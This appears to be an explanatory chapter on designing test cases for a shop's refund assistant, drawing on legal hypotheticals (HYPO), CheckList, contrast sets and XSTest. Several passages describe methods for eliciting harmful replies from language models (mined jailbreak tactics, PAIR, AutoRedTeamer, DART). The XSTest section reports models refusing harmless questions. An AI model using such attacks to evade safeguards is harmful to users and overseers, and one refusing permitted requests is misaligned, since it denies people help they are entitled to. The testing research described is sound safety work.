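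To make new attacks, Jiang and colleagues picked a few tactics at random and had a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two classifiers removed rewrites that had gone off topic or lost the harmful intent. The method was tested on 159 requests from HarmBench, one of the public benchmarks in the Microsoft pool, and got at least one harmful reply from GPT-4 for 79.9% of them. For PAIR, in which a model revises its attack after each reply, the figure was 78.6%.

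The mined tactics helped more with variety. Jiang and colleagues gave each method 30 tries per request and measured how often it found at least one, two, three, four or five distinct successful attacks. Averaged over those five measures, the mined tactics succeeded 60.1% of the time against GPT-4 and PAIR 44.9%. Against Vicuna, a small open model, the figures were 88.1% and 59.5%, even though PAIR was slightly better at finding a single success. This is good evidence that a varied pool helps a tester find more than one distinct attack, at least for the models of 2024.

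Attacks counted as distinct if their embeddings had a similarity below 0.75. The shop's tester should be careful about using that threshold to remove duplicates. The 31-day and 13-day messages scored 0.98 in the example above, so a program would delete one of them, and the remaining message would test only one side of the 30-day limit.

### Adding newly published attacks

A pool that nobody updates loses its value as models improve. *AutoRedTeamer* (Andy Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven existing attack methods on 240 HarmBench prompts. Six of them succeeded no more than 5% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best of the seven succeeded 96% of the time against the weaker Mixtral 8x7B. When two models both resist nearly everything in a pool, or both fail nearly everything, their scores can't show which is safer.

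AutoRedTeamer is designed to keep its attack library current with new research. It searches an academic database for attack papers from the past year, and a language model scores them on novelty, difference from the attacks already in the library and reported success. The system then writes code for the promising attacks and tests them on part of HarmBench. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the system revises the code before adding the attack to the library. The library started with four attacks developed by people, and the system added eight, some from papers and some that combined ideas from several papers.

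The system also keeps a memory of its own tests. A long-term store holds past test cases and the attacks used on them. A table records how often each attack succeeded and how many model calls it needed, and a short-term store tracks what the system has already tried on the current case. For each new test case, the system retrieves past cases with similar embeddings and uses the record of which attacks worked on them to choose what to try next.

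With the full library, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of prompts against Llama 3.1 70B, while the best of the seven other methods reached 67%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded on 28%, twice the rate of the best alternative. Against GPT-4o it reached 69%, while one competitor reached 76%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the system on Llama with only part of its library. It reached 75% with only the four human-developed attacks and 78% with only the attacks it had added. With both sets, it reached 82% according to their table and 86% according to their text. Either figure suggests that the new attacks help. But the system had checked its new attacks on part of HarmBench, the benchmark later used to measure it, which may have favoured attacks that suit that benchmark. The comparison also changes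 only the library, so it doesn't show how much the memory contributes.

The gap was wider on a second benchmark, AIR-Bench, where people selected the test cases to cover risks named in regulations and company policies. Llama 3 8B failed 21% of these fixed cases and 90% of the ones that AutoRedTeamer generated for the same categories. The age of the fixed cases can explain at most part of that difference, because AutoRedTeamer also kept revising or replacing cases that didn't work.

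The 30% threshold suits a system built to maximise its success rate, but it could mislead the shop. An attack that gets a wrong refund 2% of the time would fall far below the threshold, yet a fraudster could repeat it until the assistant paid.

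## Modifying legal cases along dimensions

When a search turns up a case that almost fits, the tester can change it until it does. Choosing what to change is hard because almost every detail of a refund request can vary, and many details, such as the colour of the headphones, don't affect the right answer. Lawyers have the same difficulty when they invent cases to test a legal rule. HYPO, the program Rissland wrote with Kevin Ashley in the 1980s, limited its changes to the kinds of fact that courts had treated as relevant.

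### Why lawyers invent cases

Law teachers use hypotheticals, which are invented sets of facts, to expose the weak points of a doctrine. *Examples In The Legal Domain* (Rissland, 1982) gives a series about Aunt Tillie, who tells her nephew Charlie that he is a nice boy and promises him $10,000. A court would not normally enforce this promise, because Charlie gives nothing in return, or in legal terms, no "consideration". In the next version, Charlie offers her a painting he made in third grade. In another, he offers the same painting but his surname is Picasso. Courts aren't supposed to ask whether consideration is worth enough, but the surname makes it hard not to. In yet another version, Charlie offers nothing but has put down a non-refundable deposit on a car. A different doctrine, which protects people who rely on a promise, now suggests that the court should enforce it.

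Each version changes so little that a student whose answer changes can see which fact was responsible. Rissland was trying to generate these cases by computer, using the retrieval and modification steps from her work with Soloway.

Judges have a more pressing reason to invent cases, because American courts follow precedent. This means roughly that they decide like cases alike, so a ruling also affects people who aren't in court. In *The Supreme Court's Use of Hypothetical Questions at Oral Argument*, Prettyman (1984), a lawyer who argued before the US Supreme Court, thinks the Justices may use hypothetical questions to test "the outer reaches" of the ruling that an advocate wants, though he allows that they may sometimes just want to relieve a dull day. He recommends that advocates rehearse. Justice Stevens once asked him a question at argument that a young colleague had already asked in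 rehearsal. Prettyman couldn't answer it at the rehearsal and had spent a week working out a reply.

In *Lynch v. Donnelly*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the city of Pawtucket, Rhode Island, could include a nativity scene in its Christmas display. The Constitution forbids the government to establish a religion. According to the Federalist Society, the display also had a Santa Claus house and a Christmas tree. *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (Rissland and Ashley, 1986) quotes some of the Justices' questions. They asked the city's lawyer whether the city could show the nativity scene without Santa and the trees, and whether it could put up a cross at Easter. They asked the opposing lawyer about a nativity scene reduced to one barely visible ornament on the tree. They also asked about a display of three camels in the desert and a star, and whether the city's museum could show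 religious paintings.

Rissland and Ashley group these changes by a few scales, including the display's location and size, its religious content, and the degree of government involvement. Most of the questions change the case along one of these scales.

The Justices also asked about real events, such as a mass the Pope had held on the National Mall, with hundreds of extra police and closed streets. *Is It Illegal for the Government to Keep Christ in Christmas?* (Christianity Today, 1983) reported that they also brought up chaplains in state legislatures, whom the Court had approved the term before. The city won five to four. Some of the invented cases resembled later disputes. In 1989, as Reason notes, the Court ruled against a nativity scene in a courthouse.

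In *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, the Justices varied a number instead. The film studios' lawyer argued that Sony was responsible for illegal copying if it sold video recorders knowing that customers would use them to copy protected programmes. A Justice asked him to suppose that the owners of 10% of all programmes didn't mind copying. The lawyer thought 10% too small to matter, so the Justice tried 50%. The lawyer then argued that Sony would be liable even if only one programme had copyright protection. Finally, a Justice asked whether Xerox would be liable if somebody told the company that people were making illegal copies on its machines. The lawyer replied, "To be consistent, Your Honor, I'd have to say yes," which the Justice called a rather extreme position.

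The lawyer's rule covered the Xerox case, but few people would accept the result. The Court ruled for Sony because the recorder had substantial lawful uses. The transcript shows how an advocate can follow a rule one step at a time to a conclusion he would never have volunteered, though it can't show that the Xerox question changed anyone's vote.

### How HYPO describes a case

HYPO dealt with trade secrets in software. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has made a reasonable effort to keep secret. The owner can sue a competitor who obtains or uses it improperly. In 1986 the program's case base held about a dozen leading cases, each with slots for the plaintiff (the party that sues), the defendant, the claim and the facts.

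Cases that are alike in law may have little else in common. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* mentions a line of decisions in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous but didn't look it. A search by text similarity probably wouldn't group these cases together.

HYPO compared cases by their dimensions instead. A dimension is a legally relevant scale along which a case can become stronger or weaker for one side. Rissland and Ashley counted facts as relevant if a court had decided a real claim of that kind and expressly noted the presence or absence of such facts. A dimension has several parts, and the one for secrets that the plaintiff disclosed voluntarily works like this:

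- The prerequisites are the facts that must hold before the dimension applies. Here, the two companies compete, the plaintiff has confidential product information, the defendant has gained access to it, and the plaintiff has told some outsiders.
- The focal slot is the fact that HYPO changes, which is the number of outsiders told.
- The range is the set of values the slot can take, in this case whole numbers from 0 upwards.
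- The direction records which way to move the value to help the plaintiff. Fewer outsiders make the plaintiff's case stronger.

The dimension also records the type of claim, the reason the facts matter, and the decided cases to which it applies. Four dimensions are enough to follow HYPO's main example. "Vertical" knowledge in the last row means information about how customers run their businesses, not technical information about a product.

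| Dimension | What HYPO changes | What helps the plaintiff | Decided case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets voluntarily disclosed | number of outsiders told | fewer | *Midland-Ross*: the plaintiff told 100 people and lost |
| Disclosures subject to restriction | share of those outsiders bound to secrecy | a larger share | *Data-General*: the plaintiff told 6,000 people, all bound to secrecy, and won |
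| Competitive advantage gained | development expense the defendant saved | a larger saving | *Telex v. IBM*: Telex hired an IBM employee, saved time and money, and lost |
| Vertical knowledge | subject of the information | technical information | *Automated Systems*: the information was vertical and the plaintiff lost |

The shop's 30-day condition fits the same pattern. Its prerequisite is that the customer bought the product from the shop, its focal slot is the number of days since purchase, and fewer days help the customer.

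Before it creates hypothetical cases, HYPO analyses the seed case to find which dimensions apply and which are near misses, meaning that they would apply if the case had one more fact. The list of near misses therefore suggests which facts to add. Rissland's earlier work with Soloway used "near miss" differently, for a stored example that failed one constraint.

### Widget-King v. Cupcake

Rissland and Ashley demonstrate the program on an invented dispute between Widget-King and Cupcake, which make competing products. Cupcake gained access to confidential information about Widget-King's product and so saved money developing its own. The competitive advantage dimension applies. Voluntary disclosure is a near miss because Widget-King has told no outsiders, and vertical knowledge is another because the facts don't specify what the information is about.

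HYPO has five heuristics, or rules of thumb, for changing the seed case.

| Heuristic | Change to the facts | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make a near-miss dimension apply | Widget-King has told 5 outsiders | the missing prerequisite |
| 2. Make the case weaker or stronger on a dimension that applies | Widget-King has told 150 outsiders | *Midland-Ross*, where 100 was too many |
| 3. Move to a related dimension | all the outsiders have signed nondisclosure agreements | *Data-General* |
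| 4. Go to an extreme | Widget-King has told 6,000 people, then 10,000,000 | *Data-General*, then the highest number HYPO allows |
| 5. Move the case towards one that the weaker side would like to cite | Cupcake has paid a former Widget-King employee to use the information | *Telex v. IBM* |

After the second change, Cupcake can argue that a company lost after telling only 100 people. Widget-King can reply that another company told 6,000 and won. (One passage of the paper gives 100 for *Data-General*, but the appendix and the rest of the example have 6,000.) The nondisclosure agreements explain why the company that told more people won. Someone who recorded only the number of outsiders would find the two decisions contradictory and couldn't predict the result of a case with 150.

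Rissland and Ashley call *Data-General* a conflict example because it is weak for the plaintiff on one dimension and strong on another. The third heuristic uses such conflicts. Once everybody who knows Widget-King's secret has signed an agreement, *Data-General* supports Widget-King, and HYPO can raise the number of people who know the secret to 6,000 without going beyond a decided case.

At 10,000,000 it has gone well beyond. Rissland and Ashley admit that the program lacks the knowledge that a secret shared with ten million people is no longer a secret, whatever they have signed. It can only detect that two dimensions conflict and that an extreme value on one may make the conflict irrelevant. A person has to recognize what is wrong with the case. Rissland and Ashley add that the question was a practical one, since companies had begun selling software to a mass market.

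The fifth heuristic creates a "near win". Suppose Widget-King's information is about its customers' businesses, so Cupcake can cite *Automated Systems*. To make the case look more like *Telex*, where the owner of the secret won, Widget-King's lawyers can suppose that the information halved development time, then that it cut both time and expense to a quarter, and then that Cupcake paid a former employee a large sum for it. Eventually, the weakness that decided *Automated Systems* may no longer seem decisive.

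A change can also create new near misses. When HYPO adds the nondisclosure agreements, a dimension about whether an agreement has consideration becomes relevant. HYPO can then modify the case so that the people who signed received nothing of value for their promise, which is the same problem Charlie has with Aunt Tillie.

### Changes with and without a precedent

Rissland and Ashley had HYPO choose a new value by first looking for a decided case further along the dimension and moving the seed case past it, as it did with 150. If it finds no such case, it changes the value in the right direction by a more or less arbitrary amount. This second method is easier, but nobody can predict how the resulting case relates to the precedents.

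The first method helps determine the expected behaviour, but only in one direction. In *Midland-Ross*, a company lost after telling 100 outsiders. If 100 were too many, then 150 are too many as well, provided nothing else differs. Lawyers call this arguing *a fortiori*, "from the stronger". The decision doesn't settle what should happen with 50, because the limit could be anywhere below 100.

A tester at the shop can use the same reasoning where the refund policy is vague. Suppose the managers have ruled that a box with a 10-centimetre tear in its wrapping counts as opened. If the tester lengthens the tear to 20 centimetres, the assistant should still refuse the refund. If the tester shortens it to 5 centimetres, the expected behaviour is undefined until a manager decides.

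Arbitrary changes can still be useful. An earlier version of HYPO had a very strong case for the plaintiff, involving unique technical knowledge of computer hardware. The program accidentally changed this to knowledge of bank accounting, which made *Automated Systems* seem to favour the defendant. But the attorney using the program saw at once that the knowledge in *Automated Systems* was neither unique nor hard to learn elsewhere, and that this difference could support an argument for protecting vertical knowledge too. Rissland and Ashley then added heuristics that could produce such cases on purpose. However, it took a lawyer to recognise the new argument, and their paper reports no trial measuring how often HYPO's planned changes suggest one.

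A series of small changes to a case can seem to prove more than it does. *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, describes Thorne McCarty's earlier attempt to model the opinions in *Eisner v. Macomber*, a US tax case. The Court had to decide whether extra shares that a company had given its shareholders were taxable income. Everyone agreed that a cash payment was taxable. Justice Brandeis moved from the shares to cash through hypotheticals in which the company gives out preferred stock, then bonds, then long-term notes, then short-term notes. If no step changes the answer, the shares are taxable too.

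Justice Pitney started from a different agreed case, in which shares rise in value but the company distributes nothing, so no tax is due. He argued that owning 3,300 of 75 million shares is the same as owning 2,200 of 50 million, the taxpayer's position without the extra shares. Both are 0.0044% of the company. Pitney, writing for the majority, and Brandeis, in dissent, each assumed that his own changes did not affect the outcome, yet they reached opposite results. Small edits to a test case carry the same risk, because somebody has to justify the claim that the expected behaviour stays the same.

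### Propose a rule, attack it, respond

HYPO produced hypotheticals and arguments from precedents, but it had no full model of how an advocate revises a rule in answer to a judge. Ashley, Lynch and colleagues, in *A Process Model of Legal Argument with Hypotheticals*, later described that exchange in three steps:

1. The advocate proposes a "test", meaning a general rule that decides the case in the client's favour.
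2. The judge poses a hypothetical to show that the rule is too broad or too narrow. A rule is too broad if it covers the hypothetical but gives the wrong result there. It is too narrow if the hypothetical deserves the same result as the real case but the rule doesn't provide it.
3. The advocate keeps the rule and defends its result, modifies it, or abandons it for another.

Their main example is *California v. Carney*. Drug agents had searched a motor home in a San Diego parking lot without a warrant. Police can sometimes search a car without a warrant, partly because the driver could leave with the evidence, but they normally need one to search a home.

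The state's lawyer proposed that police need no warrant for a self-propelled vehicle with wheels. A Justice suggested that this was too broad and asked what would happen if the motor home had spent three months in a mobile home park, connected to water and electricity. The lawyer kept his rule, answering that police can't tell how long a vehicle has been there. After further questions, he replaced the requirement for wheels with one for "indicia of mobility", or signs that the thing can move. A Justice then asked about a tent beside the motor home, since the owner could move the tent just as quickly. The lawyer kept the rule again, arguing that police can recognise a vehicle more easily than they can tell whether somebody lives in a tent.

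Carney's lawyer modified his rule twice. He first proposed that police need a warrant to search anything with the signs of a home. A Justice described a large Cadillac with curtains and a bed, so the lawyer limited the rule to signs that an observer could reasonably see. When a Justice described a van driving down the road, he added an exception for vehicles about to move. This excluded the van but not his client's parked motor home.

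The Court allowed the search. It held that police need no warrant for a vehicle that can use the highway and is standing in a place where people don't regularly live. In *A case study of hypothetical and value-based reasoning in US Supreme-Court cases*, Bench-Capon and Prakken trace the condition about location to the hypotheticals. The written opinion contains no hypotheticals, so it doesn't show how the Court may have arrived at its rule.

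Bench-Capon and Prakken also make "too narrow" more precise. The rule "no warrant is needed if it has wheels and an engine" doesn't apply to tents, so a tent can't refute it. The objection that the rule is too narrow works only if the advocate means that police may skip the warrant if, and only if, the thing has wheels and an engine.

They also point out that a hypothetical often has to replace facts as well as add them, because a motor home can't be in a parking lot and a mobile home park at once. If the shop's tester moves a purchase from day 12 to day 31 but leaves the old date on the receipt, the new case contradicts itself. The assistant might then refuse the refund because the dates don't match, and the tester wouldn't learn whether it applies the 30-day limit correctly.

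The three steps help test the instructions that the shop gives its assistant. An instruction to refuse a refund whenever the customer mentions opening a box is too broad, because the customer may have opened only the outer shipping carton. An instruction to refuse only when the customer says "opened" is too narrow, because it misses someone who writes "I tried them once". In both cases the assistant can follow its instructions and still give the wrong answer, so the tester should change the instructions before blaming the model.

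Ashley and colleagues used the three steps in LARGO, a program that helps law students diagram Supreme Court arguments. It checks their diagrams but doesn't invent hypotheticals. In a 2006 trial with 28 volunteers, students with lower law-school admission scores learned more from the diagrams than from working with text. The benefit did not reappear in 2007 among 70 students who had to take part. In a third study, third-year students drew diagrams with more connections than first-year students did. The third study is some evidence that the three-step model describes a skill law schools teach, but it doesn't show that LARGO teaches that skill.

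### Why hypotheticals faded

Work on computational legal reasoning continued after HYPO but largely stopped using hypotheticals. *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?* (Bench-Capon, 2023) attributes this to the stage at which later programs began their work. After accepting the facts, a court must decide which legal factors they establish, use those factors to resolve the issues, and use the issues to reach an outcome. A factor is a feature that is either present or absent and always favours the same side.

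HYPO began with facts, whereas its best-known successor, CATO, began with factors that a person had already assigned. Ashley developed CATO with Vincent Aleven to teach students how to distinguish cases. Bench-Capon's review of HYPO lists CATO's factors, including one that covers disclosure to outsiders and favours the defendant. That factor is present whether Widget-King has told 5 people or 150, so changing the number from 5 to 150 would not change CATO's description of the case.

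The only remaining hypotheticals add or remove a whole factor, and the other side can easily answer that the real case is different. Bench-Capon argues that hypotheticals operate in the step from facts to factors, where people can still dispute which side a fact favours. He adds that researchers came to concentrate on justifying decisions already made. Judges, however, use most of their hypotheticals while they are still deciding.

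The explanation fits the designs of the programs, but HYPO complicates it. Bench-Capon's review counts 13 dimensions in the version that Ashley described in 1990, although the 1986 paper had reported about 30. Ten of the 13 were yes-or-no facts, such as whether a nondisclosure agreement existed. Only the competitive advantage, the number of outsiders told and the security measures had a range of values. Bench-Capon also thinks that the final system used hypotheticals less than people might have hoped. So even a program that began with facts had few scales to move a case along, and the change from 5 to 10,000,000 was an unusually good example.

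The refund rule has a similar mix. The number of days is a scale. The state of the box and the receipt look like yes-or-no facts, but both can have in-between cases, such as a torn box or a photograph of a receipt. If the shop's files contain only "opened: yes", the tester can't tell which old cases were borderline.

### Switching points

To bring hypotheticals back, Bench-Capon uses the idea of a switching point, the place on a dimension where a factor starts or stops applying. Decided cases usually narrow down its position without fixing it. His example is the scale of security measures in HYPO, which has eight levels from weakest to strongest:

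1. minimal measures
2. controlled access to the premises
3. restrictions on visitors
4. restrictions on employees' entry
5. a product marked confidential
6. a trade secrets programme for employees
7. restrictions on printed copies
8. nondisclosure agreements with employees

Suppose courts have found level 2 inadequate and level 5 adequate, so the switching point must lie between them. In a new case, the plaintiff had restricted visitors (level 3), and the defendant wants the court to find this inadequate. The defendant can argue that even restricting employees (level 4) would not have been enough. If the court accepts this, it must also find level 3 inadequate, because level 3 is weaker.

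The argument is weaker if the levels are reversed. If the plaintiff had restricted employees, the defendant could argue that restricting visitors would not have been enough. The court could agree and still find the stronger measure adequate, because the hypothetical only casts doubt on the line falling just above level 2. The defendant would therefore prefer a hypothetical with stronger measures than the plaintiff took, but the stronger they are, the more likely the court is to reject the claim that they would be inadequate.

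The same reasoning works when a factor depends on two scales. Bench-Capon imagines a precedent in which saving six months and $60,000 counted as a competitive advantage. In the new case, the defendant saved the same amount of money but only five months. The plaintiff can argue that three months would have been enough with that much money saved, and if the court agrees, five months must be enough too.

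Bench-Capon considers hypotheticals especially important where there are few precedents and the boundaries are uncertain. The shop is in that position with its torn boxes. Suppose the managers have ruled that a box with a 2-centimetre tear is unopened and one with a 10-centimetre tear is opened. A tester who has a message about a 4-centimetre tear could ask them about that length, or could ask about 6 centimetres instead. If they decide that a box with a 6-centimetre tear is unopened, the answer also covers 3, 4 and 5 centimetres. If they decide that it is opened, the 4-centimetre case remains undecided, but the switching point must lie between 2 and 6 centimetres.

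## Modifying prompts with defined operators

HYPO could change one fact at a time because somebody had already sorted each case into slots. The shop's customers write ordinary sentences, in which one word may decide the refund while others may not matter. To modify hundreds of these messages, a tester first has to define operators, which are edits that turn one case into another. Rissland and Soloway's program had an operator that put parentheses around an atom, and HYPO's heuristics for moving a case along a dimension served as operators on legal facts.

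### The four parts of an operator

An operator needs a precondition that defines which cases it applies to, an edit, a list of what must stay fixed, and a statement of how the edit affects the expected behaviour. The tester needs that statement because a test case consists of both an input and an expected behaviour.

Suppose a customer writes on day 30 that her headphones are still sealed and she has the receipt. The managers have confirmed that day 30 is within the return window, so the assistant should refund her. The tester could apply any of these operators to her message.

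| Operator | Precondition | Edit | What must stay fixed | Expected behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | the message gives the date, the state of the box and the proof of purchase | new wording and word order | all three facts, and what the customer wants | still a refund |
| Move day 30 to day 31 | the return falls on day 30 and meets the other two conditions | a purchase date one day earlier, in the message and in the shop's records | the box, the receipt and the rest of the wording | a refusal, because the return is late |
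| Remove the receipt | the customer has a receipt and meets the other two conditions | the customer says she has lost it | the date, the box and the rest of the wording | a refusal, because she has no receipt |

Rewording is an outcome-preserving edit because the assistant should do the same thing before and after it. Changing the date and removing the receipt are outcome-changing edits.

The operator needs a precondition because whether an edit changes the outcome depends on the seed case. If the customer had opened the box, the assistant should refuse on both day 30 and day 31, so moving the date would add a second reason for refusal without changing the decision.

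The wording of the edit also matters. If a tester removes the receipt by deleting the sentence that mentions it, the assistant should probably ask for one before deciding. If the edited prompt says the customer has lost the receipt, the assistant should refuse.

### What a pair of cases can reveal

An assistant that refuses the day-31 request passes, but it may have applied the 30-day limit or it may refuse everybody. Sending the same message with day 30 helps to show which. If the assistant pays on day 30 and refuses on day 31, it is probably using the date. If it pays both times, it is ignoring the limit or has it wrong. If it refuses both times, it either has some other reason to refuse or puts the limit too early.

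An assistant that ignores the date can still get both cases right by chance, because the same message can get different replies. If it pays with probability *p* whatever the customer says about the date, it gets both cases right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/4. If the tester runs each message five times, it gets all ten replies right at most (1/4)^5 of the time, or about once in 1,000. So one correct pair is weak evidence that an assistant uses the date, and five correct pairs are much stronger evidence.

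Correct answers to both messages in a pair still don't prove that the assistant counts days. It may refuse whenever a message contains the number 31, and answer wrongly when a customer gives a date instead, as in "I bought them on 3 March". The tester needs more pairs that express the same boundary in other ways. It also helps to check that the two messages differ in only one fact. If an edit adds a sentence about a lost receipt, it also makes the message longer. A careful tester would add an irrelevant sentence of similar length to another copy and see whether that changes the answer.

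Outcome-preserving pairs can show a tester that the assistant has made an error without the tester having to work out which answer is wrong. If the assistant pays one customer and refuses another who has said the same thing in different words, at least one decision must be wrong. However, an assistant that pays everybody passes every such pair, because it gives both customers the same answer.

### From Winston's arch to contrast sets

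In 1970, Patrick Winston used pairs like these at MIT to teach a program concepts such as "arch" from structures made of toy blocks. Some of the most useful examples were what he called near misses, structures that just failed to be arches. One had a block across the top of two uprights that touched each other. It matched a real arch in every other way, so the program could infer that an arch needs a gap between its uprights. A tester already knows which difference matters and uses the same kind of pair to find out whether the model recognizes it.

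*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made both kinds of edit part of a general testing method called CheckList. An invariance test applies an outcome-preserving edit and fails if the answer changes. A directional test applies an edit that should change the answer in a particular direction and fails if the answer moves the wrong way. The paper adapted both tests from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks how two outputs relate.

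They tried the method on programs that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold for sentiment analysis, which means rating a text as positive, negative or neutral. The texts were tweets to airlines. These are the shares of tests that each program failed:

| Edit | Expected effect | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one place name for another | none | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Swap one person's name for another | none | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
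| Swap two neighbouring letters | none | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a positive phrase, such as "You are extraordinary." | no less positive | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Add a negative phrase, such as "You are lame." | no more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

The tweets needed no labels because each test compares a program's two answers. The shop could likewise run thousands of real chats through its assistant without deciding the right answer to each one. But a program that rated every tweet neutral would pass all five tests in the table. CheckList therefore includes a third type, the minimum functionality test, which is a set of simple cases with known answers. All three commercial programs failed at least 90% of the cases with a negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

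Whether an edit changes the correct answer can depend on where it is made. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two models, BERT and RoBERTa, that decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Both had scored about 91% on the standard test for this task. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not change the answer, but BERT failed this test 11.8% of the time and RoBERTa 9.4%. Replacing the name in only one question should make the questions different, and BERT failed this test 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa 30.1%.

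A pair can also show that a model uses a fact it should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model short passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman wasn't the doctor, it wrongly picked her only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the bias reversed.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a small trial in which 18 people spent two hours testing the Quora model. Participants without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they thought worth fixing, while those given CheckList's list of language abilities to test and its tools for generating cases found 6.2. This is decent evidence that a structured list helps people find faults, but the participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the trial gives no evidence about invariance or directional tests. Microsoft's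 sentiment team used all three types in a five-hour session and found many bugs it hadn't known about in a product that customers were already using.

Most of CheckList's edits are simple enough for a program to apply. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead relied on researchers who knew the material well to edit test items from ten standard datasets by hand. These researchers made small changes that usually altered the right answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model counts as consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. If the edits reverse a yes-or-no answer, a model that ignores them can be right half the time and still have a consistency of zero.

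On a reading test with questions about numbers, the model's score fell from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it was consistent on 39% of the sets. On film reviews the score fell less, from 93.8% to 84.2%, and consistency was 77.8%. The lowest consistency that had a clear explanation came from a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the words "with forks" describe the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. The parser was consistent on only 17.3% of such sets. There were usually just two plausible readings, so it must have almost always kept the same one whatever came after "with". This problem had not shown up on a standard test, where the same parser scored 95.7%.

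To check whether the edited items were harder, Gardner and colleagues had researchers answer edited items that someone else had written, on four of the datasets. The researchers scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower than on the originals, while the models' scores on those datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. So difficulty or ambiguity probably explains some of the models' drop, especially on the dataset where people lost 6.8 points, but not most of it.

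Gardner and colleagues wrote the edits without checking a model's responses, to avoid tailoring them to one model's quirks. They describe adversarial examples as almost the opposite of contrast sets. An adversarial edit changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same, whereas a contrast edit changes the correct answer to test whether the model's answer changes to match. They also warn that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near a seed case but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can write out every neighbouring case.

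Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives, some added a hint of sarcasm, and some just changed three stars to eight. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained only on revised reviews likewise did poorly on the originals. Training on both sets raised accuracy to 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the revised reviews. BERT did better on the reviews, but in a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy dropped by more than 30 points when the workers revised the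 first sentence.

Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, and the places they edited overlapped by only about 25% on average, and by 16% for the longest reviews. Asking for the smallest change therefore doesn't reliably produce the same edit, at least in a long text, so a tester who wants comparable pairs has to say which fact to change.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

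Testers can also use edits that change the correct response to test refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Small edits to these, such as replacing the Python process with a person, produced 200 questions that a model should refuse. There are fewer unsafe questions because, in four of the ten categories, each one is paired with two safe questions.

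The test includes unsafe questions to catch models that will answer anything. Mistral 7B, a small open model, fully refused only 0.8% of the safe questions, but it also answered more of the unsafe ones than any other model. After Röttger and colleagues added safety instructions to its prompt, it answered fewer unsafe questions but fully refused 9.6% of the safe ones and partly refused another 9.2%. Llama 2, with the instructions Meta originally supplied, fully refused 38% of the safe questions, including one that asked where to buy a can of coke, which it treated as a request for drugs. Without those instructions, it refused 14%. GPT-4 refused 6.4% of the safe questions and answered only one of the unsafe ones.

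Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to models reacting to individual words. The pairs support this explanation, since many of the safe questions contain an alarming word in a context that makes it harmless. Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed a violent act somewhere safe, such as a video game, often after acknowledging that the question was about a game. But GPT-4's false refusals mostly concerned the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, and the type of request seems to have triggered them.

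The judges counted any direct attempt to answer a safe question as a success, even if the answer was inaccurate. XSTest therefore measures willingness to answer. The shop would need a stricter standard, because an assistant that replied "Yes, of course!" to a valid refund request and then paid the wrong amount would pass under this one.

The XSTest figures describe models from 2023, and evidence about recent ones is uneven. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that small edits to a harmful request could still turn a refusal into an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused more than 95% of 97 harmful requests as written, but for 11 of 167 combinations of model and refused request, at least one edited version got a harmful answer. On excessive refusal, the paper quotes documentation in which Anthropic acknowledges that Claude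 Opus 4.8, in a test of social bias, abstains from questions it has enough information to answer. The quoted sentence gives no rate, and a bias test differs from ordinary requests for help, so it shows only that some excessive caution remains.

### Edits under a distance limit

The operators so far change something that a person can name. Another approach is to let a program make any edit at all, as long as the new prompt stays close to the old one. Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, use this approach to find out on which topics a small change can push a model into a toxic reply. They write the task like this:

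maximise over θ: E[ R(P, M(T_θ(P))) ]

subject to: dist(P, T_θ(P)) ≤ ε for every P

Here *P* is a seed prompt, *T_θ* is an editing program with adjustable parameters θ, and *M* is the target model. *R* scores how harmful the model's reply is, and *E* takes the average over all the seed prompts. The second line, the proximity constraint, limits the distance between the seed and its edited version to a budget, ε, which the tester sets.

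Their method, called DART, borrows from text-diffusion models, which produce text by correcting a noisy version of the whole passage. An ordinary language model has to write the prompt out again word by word, which makes it hard to control how much changes. DART works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns the seed prompt into a list of numbers.
2. The editing program produces a second list of the same length, known as noise, and subtracts it from the first.
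3. Another program, vec2text, turns the result back into words. It guesses a sentence, compares the sentence's embedding with the one it wants, and revises.
4. The target model answers the new prompt, and a classifier scores the answer for toxicity.
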